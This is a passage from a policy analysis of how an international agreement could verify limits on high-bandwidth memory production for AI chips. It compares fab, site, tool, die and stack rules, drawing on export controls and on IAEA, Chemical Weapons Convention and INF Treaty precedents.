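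The limit on etch rate has a similar weakness, because it is aimed at mass production and a diversion can be small. A machine that etches 5 micrometres a minute would take 10 minutes to etch a 50-micrometre hole, so it could process 1,000 wafers in about a week of continuous running, not counting loading and cleaning. An agreement should therefore drop the rate requirement and lower the ratio to about 4:1. It would also have to add plating machines, temporary bonders and thermocompression bonders, which neither entry covers.

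The same export rules let suppliers send less advanced equipment to certain listed plants that don't make advanced chips. The supplier must notify the bureau 45 days before shipping, report the installation within 30 days, and confirm every year that the plant isn't using the equipment for advanced chips. If the supplier learns that the plant has changed its use, it must report the change within one business day. Only one company qualified when the rules came out. A treaty could use much the same reporting schedule, but it should put the duty on the plant's owner as well, since a domestic toolmaker might help its government cheat.

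The IAEA has long checked equipment against declarations. States give it design information about each nuclear plant, and inspectors visit during construction and operation to see whether the plant matches. States originally had to provide the information at least 180 days before nuclear material arrived. In the early 1990s, after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme, the IAEA began asking for it as soon as a state decided to build. States must also report planned changes that matter for inspections.

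Memory plants change their machines far more often than nuclear plants do, so inspectors could not review every change, but they could review changes to a short list of tools for making vias and stacking chips. A floor plan marking those machines would reveal much less than the settings of each machine.

The IAEA also distinguishes a closed-down plant from a decommissioned one, whose owner has removed the essential equipment or made it unusable. By this standard, a former HBM plant with idle TSV tools has only closed down. The draft by Scher and colleagues would end monitoring of such a plant, so the distinction would be a good addition to it.

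The Chemical Weapons Convention is a precedent for converting weapons plants to peaceful work. Members declared 97 former chemical weapons production facilities, of which they destroyed 74 and converted 23, mostly to civilian uses. A state that converted a plant had to destroy the plant's specialised equipment and ensure that it was no easier to turn back to weapons production than a comparable civilian plant. Inspectors then had access at any time for ten years.

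These conditions would also work well for former HBM plants. A plant could keep its scanners and ordinary etchers but would have to remove its via etchers and temporary bonders, and inspectors would keep their access for a fixed period. The treaty is a weaker precedent for know-how, because an HBM maker keeps its staff and designs and may use them legally at other plants.

Sealing tools is cheaper than removing them, but it delays the switch to high-bandwidth memory much less because idle tools are fairly quick to restart. Seals mainly provide evidence that nobody has used the tools. Removing the tools from the country could lengthen the switch from 4–8 months to 9–18 months.

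An agreement could also limit how much idle capacity a plant may keep. It might allow enough TSV capacity for the plant's declared stacked products, plus 10% for breakdowns and changes in demand. Suppose a maker sells 100,000 server modules of 256 gigabytes a month, each with 80 stacked dies of 32 gigabits, including those for error correction. At 500 working dies a wafer, the maker needs 16,000 wafers a month. If the stacks are two dies high, only the lower dies need vias, so 8,000 wafers a month go through the TSV steps. The 10% margin would be 800 wafers, almost as many as in the 1,000-wafer diversion. The limit would therefore prevent a large switch but not a small one, so inspectors would still have to look at wafers.

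### Defining the forbidden wafer

Under a die rule, a plant could not make wafers above a certain limit unless it had declared them as HBM. The limit could be a number of vias or a measure of bandwidth. American rules contain both kinds of limit, and the table applies them to three kinds of die.

| Test | HBM core die | DDR5 die | Stacked server DRAM die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth over 2 GB/s per mm² (controlled HBM, December 2024) | Unclear for a single die; an HBM4 stack has about 14 | No, about 0.05 | No, about 0.05 |
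| Cell under 0.0019 µm² or density over 0.288 Gb/mm² (advanced DRAM, December 2024) | Yes on 1a and newer; HBM3 on 1z only after stacking | Yes on 1a and newer | Yes on 1a and newer |
| Cell under 0.0026 µm² or density over 0.20 Gb/mm² (advanced DRAM, January 2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| More than 3,000 TSVs per die (advanced DRAM, January 2025) | Yes, except the top die | No | Probably not |

A single SK Hynix HBM3 die has only 0.16 gigabits per square millimetre, which is below both density limits, even though the company's DDR4 on the same node is above them. The export rules measure a stack's density over its footprint, so an eight-high HBM3 stack has about 1.3 gigabits per square millimetre. A loose HBM3 core die would have escaped the December 2024 test, because 1z cells measure roughly 0.002 square micrometres.

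The via count is a much better dividing line. Samsung said in 2016 that an HBM2 core die had over 5,000 TSVs, more than 36 times as many as its stacked DDR4 die, which implies about 140 for the DDR4 die. HBM4 has over 20,000. The limit of 3,000 falls in the wide gap between stacked DDR4 and HBM, and a treaty could probably lower it to 1,000 without affecting stacked server memory. A lower limit would make it harder to evade the treaty by designing a slower kind of HBM with just under 3,000 vias.

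The Bureau of Industry and Security counts the TSVs in a die, but a wafer early in production has none yet, so a treaty should instead count the positions that the design reserves for them. The top die in a stack never gets TSVs, so the treaty should also treat a die as HBM if it is meant for a stack with other HBM dies.

A bandwidth limit is useful as a second test. The bureau divides a stack's bandwidth by its area, so a designer can't avoid the rule by using many small stacks. An HBM4 stack that moves 2,048 gigabytes per second over 150 square millimetres, a generous footprint, has a bandwidth density of almost 14 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. A DDR5 chip with 4 connections at 8 gigabits per second each moves 4 gigabytes per second, which gives a density of about 0.05 in an 80-square-millimetre package. GDDR7, the fastest common graphics memory, has a density of roughly 0.75.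 But inspectors could apply a bandwidth limit only to a working stack or a design file, not to a half-finished wafer.

The export authorities found that a contract may bar a chip manufacturer from analysing its customer's design file, and that it is hard to judge performance from the file anyway. So in 2025 they based their rules for processors partly on the process node and an estimated transistor count, which manufacturers and packaging companies can check. These companies can also check a via count.

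The INF Treaty shows how inspectors can use one physical difference to tell a permitted product from a forbidden one. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and went on making the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. Their first stages looked similar. From 1990, American inspectors at the gate used a large X-ray machine called CargoScan to examine the second stage, where the missiles differed. The governments argued about how to operate the machine, and in March 1990 Soviet officials sent several missiles out unscanned.

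Inspectors could use a sealed infrared microscope at a memory plant's exit to detect vias, which a cargo scanner can't do. A plant that ships 100,000 wafers a month sends out about 4,000 pods, or 133 a day. Examining one wafer from each pod, at 10 minutes to an hour per wafer, would take one to six microscopes. Because a lot of 25 wafers normally holds a single product, inspectors would catch any full lot of HBM that left with its vias in place. One lot is a much smaller diversion than a monthly sample of 299 wafers can reliably detect.

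The plant could respond by hiding two HBM wafers in a pod of DDR5 wafers, which inspectors would find only 8% of the time. It could also send out wafers before making their vias, so the instrument would need to detect the positions reserved for vias too. As Votkinsk showed, the two sides should settle how to use the instrument before the agreement takes effect.

### Counting finished stacks

A stack rule would require a serial number on every HBM stack, and inspectors would track each stack from the stacking line into an accelerator. This would cost little because makers already test each stack. Inspectors would need to cover only perhaps 10 to 20 stacking plants and accelerator packaging sites.

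The 2024 export rules include a small version of this. They allow some older HBM to go to packaging sites in restricted countries if the stacks go directly from the supplier to the site. At sites not run by companies from the United States or certain allied countries, the packager must send the finished chips back, and the supplier must check that they contain as many stacks as it shipped. If the difference is more than 1%, the supplier must resolve it before sending more, or report it within 60 days.

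A 1% tolerance is too loose for the draft treaty's limit. If a site handled 40,000 stacks a month, 400 a month could disappear without triggering a report. That is enough for 80 H100s, five times the number that Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored facilities. Serial numbers would allow a tolerance of zero, since each stack could be recorded as present, used, scrapped or missing.

The larger weakness of a stack rule is that a state secretly making HBM would not register it. The rule can show that declared HBM is going where it should, but it can't reveal HBM from a plant that claims to make DDR5. Rules for finished accelerators have the same weakness, including the limit of 6,500 gigabytes per second of total memory bandwidth that helps decide which AI chips qualify for case-by-case export licensing (Federal Register, 2026).

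The table compares the five rules.

| Rule | What it would catch | What it would miss | Sites | Main cost to memory makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fab | Gives inspectors access to every advanced DRAM plant | Via lines in flash and packaging plants | About 11 large ones, 17 or so with smaller makers | Inspections even at plants with no HBM |
| Site | Via and stacking lines, wherever they are | Plants that do only the steps shared with DDR5 | Probably dozens | Inspections of packaging work |
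| Tool | New or restarted capacity, before it makes HBM | Secret machines, and misuse of tools declared for server memory | Wherever the tools are, plus their makers | Less freedom to move between products |
| Die | HBM wafers recorded as something else | Wafers that never reach the sample | Every plant the fab rule covers | Lost or delayed sample wafers |
| Stack | Declared stacks that go missing | Stacks from a hidden line | Perhaps 10 to 20 | Record-keeping |

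### Cost, secrecy and server memory

Memory makers would object to being inspected for something most of their plants don't do, but the direct cost would be small. If inspectors took 299 wafers a month from a plant that starts 100,000, and the plant threw them all away, it would lose about $6 million of its roughly $2 billion in monthly revenue, assuming CXMT's average of about $20,000 a wafer.

The loss of flexibility would cost more, because sealing or removing TSV tools would slow companies down when they move capacity between HBM and DDR5 as prices change. An agreement could let each company choose between keeping its TSV tools ready, with inspectors permanently on site, and giving up the tools in return for fewer visits. The arrangement would not stop a company from making HBM that it had declared.

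Some rules would expose more company secrets than others. Under the tool rule, inspectors would learn how many machines a company has, and a competitor with that number could estimate the company's HBM capacity. The die rule would reveal less if the instrument reported only whether the via count is above the limit, and managed access could protect other sensitive information. A design-based bandwidth test would be the most intrusive, because inspectors would have to read the design.

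A ban on via tools in ordinary memory plants would be hard to justify, because plants that make stacked server memory legitimately need vias. An agreement could instead ban stacked server memory, but this would take the largest memory modules off the market. A more sensible agreement would permit the product, limit via tools to what its sales require, and sample the wafers. This approach will get harder if ordinary DRAM adopts bonded wafers later in the decade, because via counts may then rise in commodity memory too. The technical body should review the tool limit whenever a new DRAM node enters production.

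### A state that leaves openly

A line between HBM and DDR5 can affect how long a state that has decided to leave the agreement needs to start making HBM and how much it can make at first, but it can't stop that state from making HBM.

The INF Treaty required six months' notice of withdrawal, which the United States gave in February 2019 before leaving that August. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days. If a state waited out a six-month notice period before converting a plant that still had its tools, it would have its first stacks 10 to 14 months after giving notice. But a state in a hurry would probably ignore the notice period, so the more reliable delay is the time it needs to replace any missing tools and produce the stacks.

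Stockpiles could undo much of this, especially those of wafers that already have their through-silicon vias (TSVs). The agreement should limit stocks of these wafers, spare base dies and finished stacks to a few weeks of declared use each. It should also limit total TSV capacity.

Removed tools should go to another country or a scrapyard. If they were stored in a domestic warehouse, a state could retrieve them as soon as it left the agreement, without waiting for a supplier.

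Foreign toolmakers would still have some influence over a state after it left the treaty, as Hanmi had over SK Hynix when Hanmi withdrew its service engineers. TrendForce's *U.S. Seeks to Extend Chip Equipment Controls to Maintenance* (2026) reports that American restrictions on China are spreading from new equipment to maintenance and parts. A treaty could commit its members to stop servicing the tools of any state that leaves, though this would do little against a state with its own toolmakers.
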